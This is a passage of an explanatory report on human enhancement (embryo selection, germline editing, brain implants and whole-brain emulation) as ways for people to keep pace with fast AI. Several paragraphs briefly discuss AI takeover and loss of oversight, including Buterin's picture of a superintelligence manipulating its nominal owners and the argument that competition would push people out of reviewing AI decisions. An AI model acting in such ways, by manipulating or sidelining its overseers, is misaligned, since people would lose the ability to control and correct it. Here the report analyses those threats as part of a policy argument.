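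By 2026 scores had improved. One company tested its commercial score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. On average, a sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.36 standard deviations better on a reasoning test, equivalent to explaining about 13 per cent of the variance. But the test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results. After correcting for this, the company estimated an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, or about 21 per cent of the variance. The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short test. But the company kept its method secret, so other researchers can't reproduce the score.

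The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more pessimistic in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He uses an estimate, from comparisons within families, that the variants in standard studies account for only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. This would cap the gain at about 6 points with ten embryos, however much data researchers collected. The commercial score is just below this cap before the correction for luck and well above it afterwards, so much of the disagreement is about the correction. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) put the cap at 9 points, using an estimate that common variants explain a third of the variance.

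The table applies the formula to each of these estimates. Its figures can differ slightly from those in the sources because their simulations and rounding differ.

| Share of variance captured | Gain, 5 embryos | Gain, 10 embryos | Gain, 100 embryos | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | Karavani and colleagues |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | Gusev, as a ceiling |
| 21% | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | commercial score, after correction |
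| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | Branwen, as a ceiling |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | Shulman and Bostrom |

A plausible gain for a couple with five embryos is therefore about 3 to 6 points. Actual gains may be lower because some embryos don't implant and many have the wrong number of chromosomes. The share with the wrong number rises from 35 per cent when the mother is 35 to 60 per cent when she is 40.

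It is also uncertain how far scores reflect genes that affect the brain. Emily Merchant, a critic quoted by UC Davis, argues that researchers often studied years of schooling because they had too few intelligence tests, and that the resulting scores partly reflect childhood circumstances. For example, children of rich parents may stay at school longer and share genetic variants that have nothing to do with learning. Comparing siblings, who grow up in the same home, removes most of this problem. The commercial score kept 88 per cent of its effect between siblings, so upbringing probably explains little of its success. Scores also work less well outside the populations in which researchers developed them, and the commercial score lost about a third of its effect among African Americans.

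### Repeated selection and editing

Much larger gains would require more than one round of selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes Carl Shulman's 2009 proposal. Technicians would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They could repeat this cycle before anyone was born, fitting several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up.

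If every round added as much as the first, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 57 IQ points with Shulman and Bostrom's score, or 37 with a score that captures 21 per cent of the variance. Later rounds would probably add less because selection uses up the useful variation. The scores would also become less accurate. They rely mostly on markers, which are variants that people tend to inherit along with the ones that affect the brain. Cells shuffle their chromosomes each time they make eggs or sperm, which gradually separates the markers from the variants that affect the brain.

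Editing would change the genome directly instead of waiting for good combinations to arise by chance. The physicist Stephen Hsu made the most ambitious case for it in the Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He estimated that improving all the variants that affect cognitive ability would raise it by very roughly 100 standard deviations, corresponding to an IQ of over 1,000.

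A simplified calculation shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose 5,000 variants affect intelligence equally and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, both equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each, or 10,000 in total, of which on average 5,000 are helpful. The number of helpful copies varies from person to person like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, so its standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. A person with all 10,000 helpful copies would be 5,000 above the average, which is 100 standard deviations and far more than anyone gets by chance.

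*How to Make Superbabies* sets out a roadmap for making many heritable edits at once, to improve traits from diabetes risk to intelligence. The independent researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen compares a wider range of methods in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025). He calls a method strong if it could add at least 30 IQ points or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases. He argues that the main obstacle is giving the engineered cell the right epigenome, rather than the scores or the editing tools. The epigenome is the set of chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and eggs and sperm normally acquire the right marks as they develop in the body. A stem cell grown and edited in a dish doesn't have them, so a baby made from it might not be healthy even if its DNA sequence were perfect.

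Benson-Tilsen suggests, among other methods, assembling a genome from the best whole chromosomes of several cells. This might largely avoid the epigenetic problem if the chromosomes came from cells that already had suitable marks. But chromosomes are tiny and hard to move, and he expects that sorting machines would probably break the DNA. He thinks making strong methods work would take much less than a Manhattan Project. He also says he isn't a biologist, and his estimates come from simulations of an abstract model without real DNA sequences, so they are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence about when any of them will work.

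Most of these methods involve growing cells for several generations, and cells pick up mutations as they divide. The ones that thrive in a dish may do so because their mutations promote cancer. Repeated sequencing could catch many of the damaged cells, but it would add time and expense. Benson-Tilsen thinks that selecting chromosomes from sperm would probably add few mutations, because it interrupts natural reproduction less.

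### From small effects to large ones

Gene editing requires much better knowledge of which variants cause a trait than embryo selection does. An embryo inherits long stretches of DNA whole, so a clinic can select on a marker without knowing which nearby variant causes the effect. Editing only the marker would give the child no benefit, and it might even do harm, because a variant that works well beside its usual neighbours may not work well beside different ones. Benson-Tilsen mentions this risk, though he has heard that it may be small.

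Small risks also add up over many edits. Suppose each edit has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious damage. After ten edits, a cell has about a 99 per cent chance of avoiding such damage, but after 1,000 edits the chance is about 37 per cent. Technicians would need to check the cells repeatedly and discard the damaged ones, and some damage might not show until a child had grown up.

Most variants affect several traits. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. The developers of the commercial score found mostly beneficial associations with health and other outcomes, which is reassuring about small changes. Parents can reduce the risks by selecting for health as well, but this weakens selection for IQ. If they weight four unrelated traits equally, the gain in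 each is half what it would be from selecting for that trait alone.

Animal breeders have shown that selection can take a trait far beyond its original range. Modern meat chickens grow much faster than any of their ancestors did. This supports Hsu's argument that large genetic changes are possible, but selection has also left many of these birds with serious health problems. Breeders could also accept many failures, which parents and doctors could not do with children.

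It isn't clear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. Test makers set the scale by comparing people, and an IQ of 190, six standard deviations above average, should occur about once in a billion people, so above roughly that level there is nobody to compare with. The calculation also assumes that each helpful variant adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has. That is a reasonable approximation for living people, who all have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants, but it is only a guess for someone with almost no unhelpful ones. The limits on axons and synapses would presumably apply to that person too. Gains of a few tens of points are much easier to believe, because people with such abilities already exist.

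### What clinics do now

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, reports that IVF patients in some countries can already have their embryos screened with polygenic scores. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes companies that rank embryos by overall health. One of them, Herasight, combines its disease scores into an index of longevity and says that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, fertility clinics don't offer such screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

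According to Karavani and colleagues, in 2019 American clinics could offer embryo selection for traits such as IQ, while Britain allowed embryo testing only for listed conditions and China prohibited selection for traits. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, in which he had targeted a single gene to make the children resistant to HIV. Benson-Tilsen's stronger methods remain proposals. Selection beyond a single batch of embryos depends on techniques that biologists have not yet developed for people, such as making eggs from stem cells.

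### What IQ leaves out

A higher IQ would not necessarily raise a person's throughput. IQ tests measure how well people solve problems compared with others, not how many bits per second they produce. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem still has to explain it at about the same pace as everyone else. Even if enhancement doubled the speed of human speech, reciting a model's trillion weights would still take about 6,500 years, down from 13,000.

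Intelligence can be very valuable without raising this rate. Hsu points out that Turing and von Neumann helped to create the stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory. This idea takes very few bits to describe, but most later computers used it. More people like Turing and von Neumann might make more such discoveries. This is the best argument for embryo selection as a way to help people work alongside machines. Hsu expected enhanced people to drive change for the next 100 years but thought that machines might eventually surpass them.

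The effect on memory is similarly uncertain. People with higher IQs tend to learn faster, but IQ scores don't measure how many more bits they retain. Someone who learned 20 bits every second for a century, twice Zheng and Meister's rate, would acquire about 8 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 250 gigabytes that a trillion-weight model might hold. The brain already seems to have more storage than it uses, so a bigger brain would not obviously help unless it also learned faster.

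None of these methods would let people copy what they know. A clinic could in principle give 1,000 children the same edited genome, but their synapses would still develop differently, and each child would have to learn chemistry from the beginning.

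## Would connecting brains to computers remove the human bottleneck?

A brain implant now lets a man who is paralysed and can barely speak hold conversations and keep a full-time job. He communicates at about a third of ordinary conversational speed. People who want to merge with machines expect later devices to be much faster than healthy speech, so that humans can keep up with AI. So far implants have mostly restored part of what people had lost, though at least one user moves a cursor slightly faster than the average healthy person. How much a faster connection would help depends on whether communication or thought is the slow part.

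### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, said in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*) that the company's long-term aim is a closer partnership between people and AI through a faster connection. He said that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, waiting for a person would be "like talking to a tree". He also said that speakers compress ideas into a few words and listeners expand them again, losing information at both steps. He thought implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. That is still a million times slower than a terabit per second, so by his own comparison an AI would still wait a long time for a person's input.

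Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more worried about conflict. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so humans and machines should form one team. Otherwise, humans might create digital intelligence and then fade away. He used "merge" broadly, saying it had already begun with phones and social media and might come to mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. His argument supports shared interests more than implants, because a person with an implant could still have different goals from the AI it connects to.

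Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says OpenAI helped fund the company because interfaces could give anyone a natural way to work with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to link their cortex to computers in the cloud. According to R&D World, he predicts that humans and machines will merge by 2045 and that intelligence will expand a millionfold.

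Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the most developed argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He fears humans will become pets of superintelligent machines, even if the machines are friendly. He doubts people could stay in control, because they would know less than the machines and competition would favour whoever let the machines decide. He compares the machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release.

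Buterin expects that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and he doesn't think people using tools with their hands could compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces could cut the time each exchange between person and machine takes from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and finally uploading. He also thinks human feedback at every decision would leave less high-level planning to the AI, making it less likely to act against human values. In *Phase Lock*, Pugnet (2026) calls this approach alignment by integration and argues that attempts to control AI from outside can work for only a few years.

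### How an interface reads and writes

An implanted electrode picks up electrical pulses from nearby neurons, and software looks for patterns that go with a particular intention. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. For example, if the sounds could be either "cat" or "cap", the rest of the sentence usually shows which is right. The software displays the words on a screen and can read them out in an imitation of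 his voice from before the disease.

What an implant can do depends on where its electrodes are. For cursor control, surgeons usually place them in the brain area that moves the hand, although Card's participant controlled a cursor from the speech area by imagining hand movements. Electrodes record best right beside neurons, but inserting them can damage tissue, and scarring weakens the signal over time, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. Some threads slipped out of the first patient's brain within weeks, leaving him with fewer working electrodes.

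Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes into the brain by using ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while the most ambitious current implants reach a few millimetres. Its founders say ultrasound can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size holds dozens of neurons, so the company also wants to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier to detect. Delivering those proteins would probably require gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Core Memory reports that enough gene therapy for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

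A device writes to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) describes systems that read brain activity and adjust it in response, for people whose disorders resist other treatment. Writing detailed information is harder than reading it. A decoder can guess a word from a small sample of neurons, but a device has to activate the right neurons in the right pattern to create a detailed image. Angle mentions implants that can produce about 100 tiny flashes in a blind person's field of view. If a device switched each flash on or off ten times a second, it could display up to 1,000 bits per second, though the user might recognise very little of that.

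One of the best recent results came from the eye, where the existing visual system can process an implant's signals. Holz and colleagues (2025) tested a 378-electrode retinal chip in 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 they assessed after a year, 26 could read meaningfully smaller letters on an eye chart. This is a great improvement for people who could no longer read, but their sight remained well below normal.

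### How fast are they?

Dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second, as it did for typists. Card's participant averaged 56 words a minute in daily life, or 4.7 bits per second. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated almost two million words, or only about 1.2 megabytes.

His accuracy depended on the conditions. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right. In his own conversations, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as completely correct at first, corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. He did not count a sentence as completely correct if even a plural was wrong. In copying tests, mouthing the words silently was faster than voicing them but less accurate, at 50 words a minute and 96.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 31 words a minute and over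 99 per cent.

Typing implants are slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. This was a modest advance on an earlier implant that decoded handwriting at 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The typist had started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and improved much as a typist with working fingers does. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that he got faster with practice while the decoder's design and accuracy stayed the same.

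Neuralink reports faster cursor control. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements, states that healthy people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that one participant exceeded 10 in his first week. Other participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reported that the company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when it received permission for a larger trial in people with ALS.

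Devices worn outside the skull are far behind. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a headband that combines signals from the facial muscles, the eyes and, to a small extent, the brain. They scored each movement by its difficulty in bits:

difficulty = log₂(distance ÷ target width + 1)

Moving 14 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide counts as log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Someone who does it in half a second has a throughput of 6 bits per second. The 48 healthy volunteers averaged between 5 and 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with the headband.

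The table also includes an earlier speech implant reported in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review that gives typical speeds for smartphone typing and conversation.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headband, pointing | – | 0.35–0.43 | Pino and colleagues |
| Implant, typing with attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |
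| Implant in speech area, pointing | – | 2.9 | Card and colleagues |
| Healthy person, smartphone typing | 36 | 3.0 | *Toward the Clinical Translation* |
| Implant, typing with ten imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Implant, attempted speech | 56 | 4.7 | Card and colleagues |
| Implant, attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 | *Toward the Clinical Translation* |
| Healthy person, mouse | – | 5–6 | Pino and colleagues |
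| Healthy person, mouse | – | 8–10 | Tesla Mag |
| Implant, pointing, one user's best | – | over 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Healthy person, conversation | 160 | 13 | *Toward the Clinical Translation* |

The two figures for a healthy person using a mouse differ so much because the tests and scoring differ, so the cursor results can only be compared roughly. Neuralink's best user is probably about as fast as a good mouse user. Speech implants are faster than smartphone typing but slower than talking. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute in its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Reaching that speed, about 12 bits per second, would greatly help people who can't speak, but it would only bring them close to the rate at which other people talk.

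Paradromics, where Angle works, reports a much higher rate for its device, over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This rate measures how much information the hardware can collect, and a person using it would not necessarily communicate any faster. Angle compares an interface to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. Extra electrodes can likewise make decoding more reliable without increasing the amount of information the user is trying to convey.

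These results don't rule out rates beyond the healthy range. Musk said that Neuralink intends to give its paralysed patients faster communication than healthy people have, and one of Merge Labs' founders told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". The same kind of hardware may well serve both, but today's implants mostly decode attempts to speak or move, which people already make at a limited rate. A device that bypasses weak muscles can restore that rate, but to exceed it by a factor of 1,000, the brain would have to produce something else for the device to read.

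### Would a faster channel help?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the eyes already deliver information very quickly, and that the slow step is making sense of it, which a brain implant would not speed up. He also doubted that people could download knowledge or exchange thoughts directly, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Since people can get most of the same benefits from an ordinary computer, he saw little reason for healthy people to risk surgery.

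Zheng and Meister reach the same conclusion from their estimate that people act on about 10 bits per second. Angle quotes their advice to use language wherever possible. Without brain surgery, a blind person could listen to software describe a scene, and a paralysed person could control a robot with a few spoken words, such as "Siri: sip beer".

Angle, who accepts the low rate, calculates that an interface with complete access to someone's thoughts could send all their decisions over a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959. He still defends faster interfaces, arguing that a decision rate leaves out most of experience. A blind person may want to see their children's faces, for example, and a description is a poor substitute. This is a convincing reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's case, because a richer experience doesn't let anyone think faster.

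Musk's point about compression is a stronger challenge to the sceptics. If people have complex ideas in mind and spend most of their effort putting them into words, an interface that read the ideas directly might save time. But engineers train a speech decoder by asking the user to attempt known sentences, so they know what each pattern of brain activity should mean. They have no known meaning to match to the pattern for a half-formed idea. Musk also conceded that having to compress a thought may help people find what matters in it, and he expected faster communication to be more verbose.

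Researchers could settle part of this dispute by sending a lesson through an implant and testing whether the user understood and remembered it sooner than someone who read it. Reading already delivers perhaps 28 to 45 bits per second, so the implant would have to beat that. Nobody has published such a result, so for now the measurements support Bostrom, Zheng and Meister, though those measurements come from people using ordinary senses and muscles.

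### Adding memory or a second train of thought

A better reply to the sceptics is that an implant could do some of the thinking itself. The brain's two halves work together without putting their messages into words, and an implant might eventually work with the brain in the same way. *Brain Computer Symbiosis* describes the same complementary strengths in brains and computers that Licklider did. If an implant worked through several lines of reasoning and passed on only the best one, even a slow connection might be enough.

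Memory looks like the easier of the two to add. A phone already stores more facts than anyone can learn, but its owner has to think of searching for them. Knowledge in the brain is useful partly because it comes to mind unasked, as when a mathematician notices that a new problem resembles an old one. An implant that only displayed text in the user's mind would do little more than save them from taking out a phone. To work like memory, it would have to recognise what the user was thinking about and supply relevant knowledge in a form the brain could use.

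Experiments have gone only part of the way towards removing the bottleneck. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They recorded the patterns that accompanied successful memories, then used electrical stimulation to reproduce them while the patients tried to remember new pictures. Performance improved by about 35 per cent. The device strengthened the patients' own memory but stored no facts for them. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink's users stop thinking about their hands after a few minutes and just move the cursor, which suggests that people can get used to a new output quickly. But moving a cursor without effort is far from following a second line of argument, which no implant has enabled anyone to do.

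Others propose adding living tissue to the brain. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura represents the natural brain's processing capacity as Φ and its capacity with an addition as Φ + ΔΦ. In this model, ΔΦ has no limit for either type of addition if the engineering is good enough.

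Kitamura then asks whether a person's decisions remain their own. The model assumes that the user's brain must do any processing that makes consent valid. An external machine can help, but the brain can exchange information with it no faster than Φ allows, so an implant leaves a fixed limit on genuine consent. An organoid raises the limit because it counts as part of the user's brain. But the model also assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the user's identity, so Kitamura prefers a hybrid, in which an implant supplies some of the capacity and the organoid can be smaller. In the accompanying scenario, AI improves exponentially, so eventually only organoids or hybrids can keep up.

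The result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. In the model, tissue grown in a dish is part of the person but a chip that is just as closely connected is not, and this difference is not explained. Implants also carry no identity risk by definition, because the risk depends only on the size of the organoid. In the model, even a chip that did 99 per cent of someone's thinking would pose no risk to their identity.

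Adding capacities together also leaves out what it takes to connect them. An organoid would need long wiring, just as a bigger brain does. If AI capacity doubled ten times and organoid capacity grew in proportion to weight, the user would need about 1,000 times as much tissue as in their natural brain to keep pace. The combined brain would weigh more than a tonne and use about 20 kilowatts, and only about a thousandth of it would be the original. Kitamura acknowledges that joining organoids and implants to a human brain remains a challenge for future research and that the model doesn't cover how fast the technology might develop.

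### The slowest step sets the pace

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, also applies to a person working with a machine. Suppose a project would take someone 100 hours, and machines can take over everything except five hours of human judgement. If the machines work 1,000 times faster than the person, they finish their part in about six minutes. The project takes 5.1 hours, so the team is 19.6 times faster than the person alone. Infinitely fast machines would raise this only to:

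100 hours ÷ 5 hours = 20

Running several projects at once doesn't get around the limit. In a 40-hour week, the person could supply the judgement for eight projects. Those would have taken 800 hours before, so the week's output is still 20 times as high. Enhancement that made the person's judgement twice as fast would raise the limit to 40 times. But for a human-machine team to work at even half the speed of a machine 1,000 times faster than a person, an unenhanced human could do only about a thousandth of the work.

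This is a serious problem for Buterin's plan to include human feedback at each step. Suppose a person needs two seconds to exchange messages with an AI and five seconds to think about each decision. A millisecond interface removes almost all of the two seconds, but the decision still takes five. In that time, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster could do as much thinking as the person does in 83 minutes. If the person reviewed only one decision in ten, the two could work up to ten times as fast, but the AI would make the other nine decisions alone. Competition would push people to keep reducing their share, which is the outcome Buterin hoped merging would prevent.

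A slow human step may still be worth keeping if it makes the work better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The outcome depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one test of identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

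People improve an AI's answers only if they know when to overrule it. To improve the results, someone who changes one answer in ten has to be right more often than the AI on those answers, which is hard if the AI is better overall. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors without it. They gained little from its advice, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

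The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined all date from before mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since and now outperforms people at more tasks, so more teams probably resemble the one with the hotel reviews. In those experiments, teams did relatively better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options. People can also contribute facts that the AI doesn't have, such as what a patient said last week. An implant could let people pass on such facts or reject an answer faster, but they would still have to work out which answers to reject.

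Musk suggested that people could also serve as a source of will. In his account, the cortex already works to satisfy more primitive parts of the brain, and AI might work for both. Choosing goals takes very little bandwidth, since 10 bits per second is enough to pick one of a thousand options every second. Checking whether a machine has pursued a goal properly is much harder because the person has to understand what it did, and a faster connection may not speed up that understanding.

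## Could humans keep pace by becoming software?

A person with a brain implant still thinks at the speed of neurons. Uploading would remove that limit by emulating the brain in software, which could run as fast as its hardware allowed. The emulation's owner could also copy it like any other file. Uploading would give people more of the advantages machines already have than any other enhancement, but it is also the furthest from working. Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of a worm with about 300 neurons, although biologists have had a map of its wiring for nearly 40 years.

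### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan that researchers still broadly follow. Technicians would scan a brain in microscopic detail, software would turn the images into a model of every neuron and connection, and a computer would run the model along with a simulated body. Engineers would need a complete list of parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but they wouldn't need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how the games work.

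A game console emulator reproduces what the chips do with bits and ignores individual electrons, because their exact movements make no difference to the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and brain emulation depends on it too. A brain model can leave out a synapse's molecules if a few numbers capture what the synapse does. But if single molecules often change what a person thinks, the model would have to include them and would probably be too large to run. At a workshop in 2007, most experts expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the electrical pulses of single neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

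*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or know that it had forgotten.

The first practical step is to stop the brain from decaying. One method pumps in chemicals that fix the tissue in place, then cools it for storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows images of a pig brain entered in a competition to preserve all the connections of a large mammal's brain. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports that a team linked to the company Nectome has since preserved the fine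 structure of a whole pig brain after death. This is encouraging for scanning, but nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

Technicians then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, which also destroys the brain, swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal width so cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses.

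| Nervous system | Neurons | Connections mapped by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly, male | 166,700 | all |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | about 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked |

The fly map, which is the newest, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour even with help from AI, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, so the checking would have to become almost fully automatic.

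The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes methods that might map a whole mouse brain for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron, which would reduce the human figure to about $120 billion. For the scanning alone, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, estimates that 16,000 improved light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, with $1–2 billion worth of parts.

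### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how large their synapses are, but not how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that determine a synapse's effect. Researchers can fill in some of this by recording a living animal's neurons and then mapping its brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the largest such attempt in a mouse. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse looked at natural and artificial scenes, then reconstructed a piece of its cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

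No one can record a whole human brain in this detail, because the best optical methods reach only about a millimetre into living tissue. Anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure, using rules worked out in small animals, but those rules don't exist yet, even for the worm.

The most vivid demonstration so far is a virtual fruit fly, which Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections taken from a map of a female fly's brain. When the simulated body touches virtual sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons. Activity spreads through these connections to a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and every 15 milliseconds the software turns their activity into movement. The fly finds food, stops to clean dust off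 its antennae and then eats.

Much of this behaviour comes from outside the brain model. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The developers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and they used only a few of a real fly's more than 1,000 such neurons. The simulated fly can see, but what it sees has little effect on what it does. It can barely learn, and it has no changing states such as hunger. The result shows that real wiring can produce some recognisable behaviour even when the model's neurons are very crude, but Eon Systems says it doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

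Learning is probably the hardest part to reproduce. Neuroscientists know fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds, but much less about how synapses strengthen over hours or how neurons grow new connections over weeks. To measure these changes, they would need to image the same synapses repeatedly in a working brain, but the microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue. An emulation without the rules governing these changes could hold a conversation for a minute or two but wouldn't remember it afterwards. The forum memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person after years on a drug, with the same memories but a different temperament and way of learning.

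A brain simulation can also be large and realistic without copying any individual. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on a Japanese supercomputer. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it has no individual mouse's memories. That hardly matters for medical research, but uploading a person would require the connections unique to them. Even an emulation that got 95 per cent of a brain right might act quite unlike the original. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in a male fly's brain are missing from females or have a different form in them, yet these neurons help to make the sexes behave very differently.

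### Life as a file

If the technical problems were solved, an uploaded person could save a backup before a dangerous job, pause for a century or run on faster hardware. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in under nine hours, and an output of 10 bits per second would become 10,000.

Copying an uploaded human would be slower than copying one of today's AI models but much faster than educating a person. The forum memo estimates that storing the state of a human brain's synapses would take 3 to 5 petabytes. Sending 4 petabytes over a 400-gigabit link would take about 22 hours. All of it would have to be sent, because nobody knows how to separate the few gigabytes that a person learns in a lifetime, roughly a millionth of the total, from the rest of the brain's structure.

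Copies of one brain emulation would start with matching synapses, so they might be able to pool what they learn, as copies of an AI model do. But developers average the AI copies' changes often, before the copies become too different, and nobody knows whether averaging changes to synapses would preserve what the emulations had learned.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what a society of emulations might be like. He assumed that emulations, or "ems", would arrive before AI that could replace most workers. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand humans. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and the economy might double every month or so, because new workers could be made as quickly as the computers they run on.

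Even so, most ems would be poor. Suppose a skilled em earns $50 an hour and its hardware costs $5 an hour to rent. Whoever runs another copy makes $45 an hour, so owners keep adding copies until competition pushes wages down to little more than the rent. Ordinary humans couldn't live on those wages. Hanson expected nearly all of them to lose their jobs, though people who owned shares or land could become rich as the economy grew.

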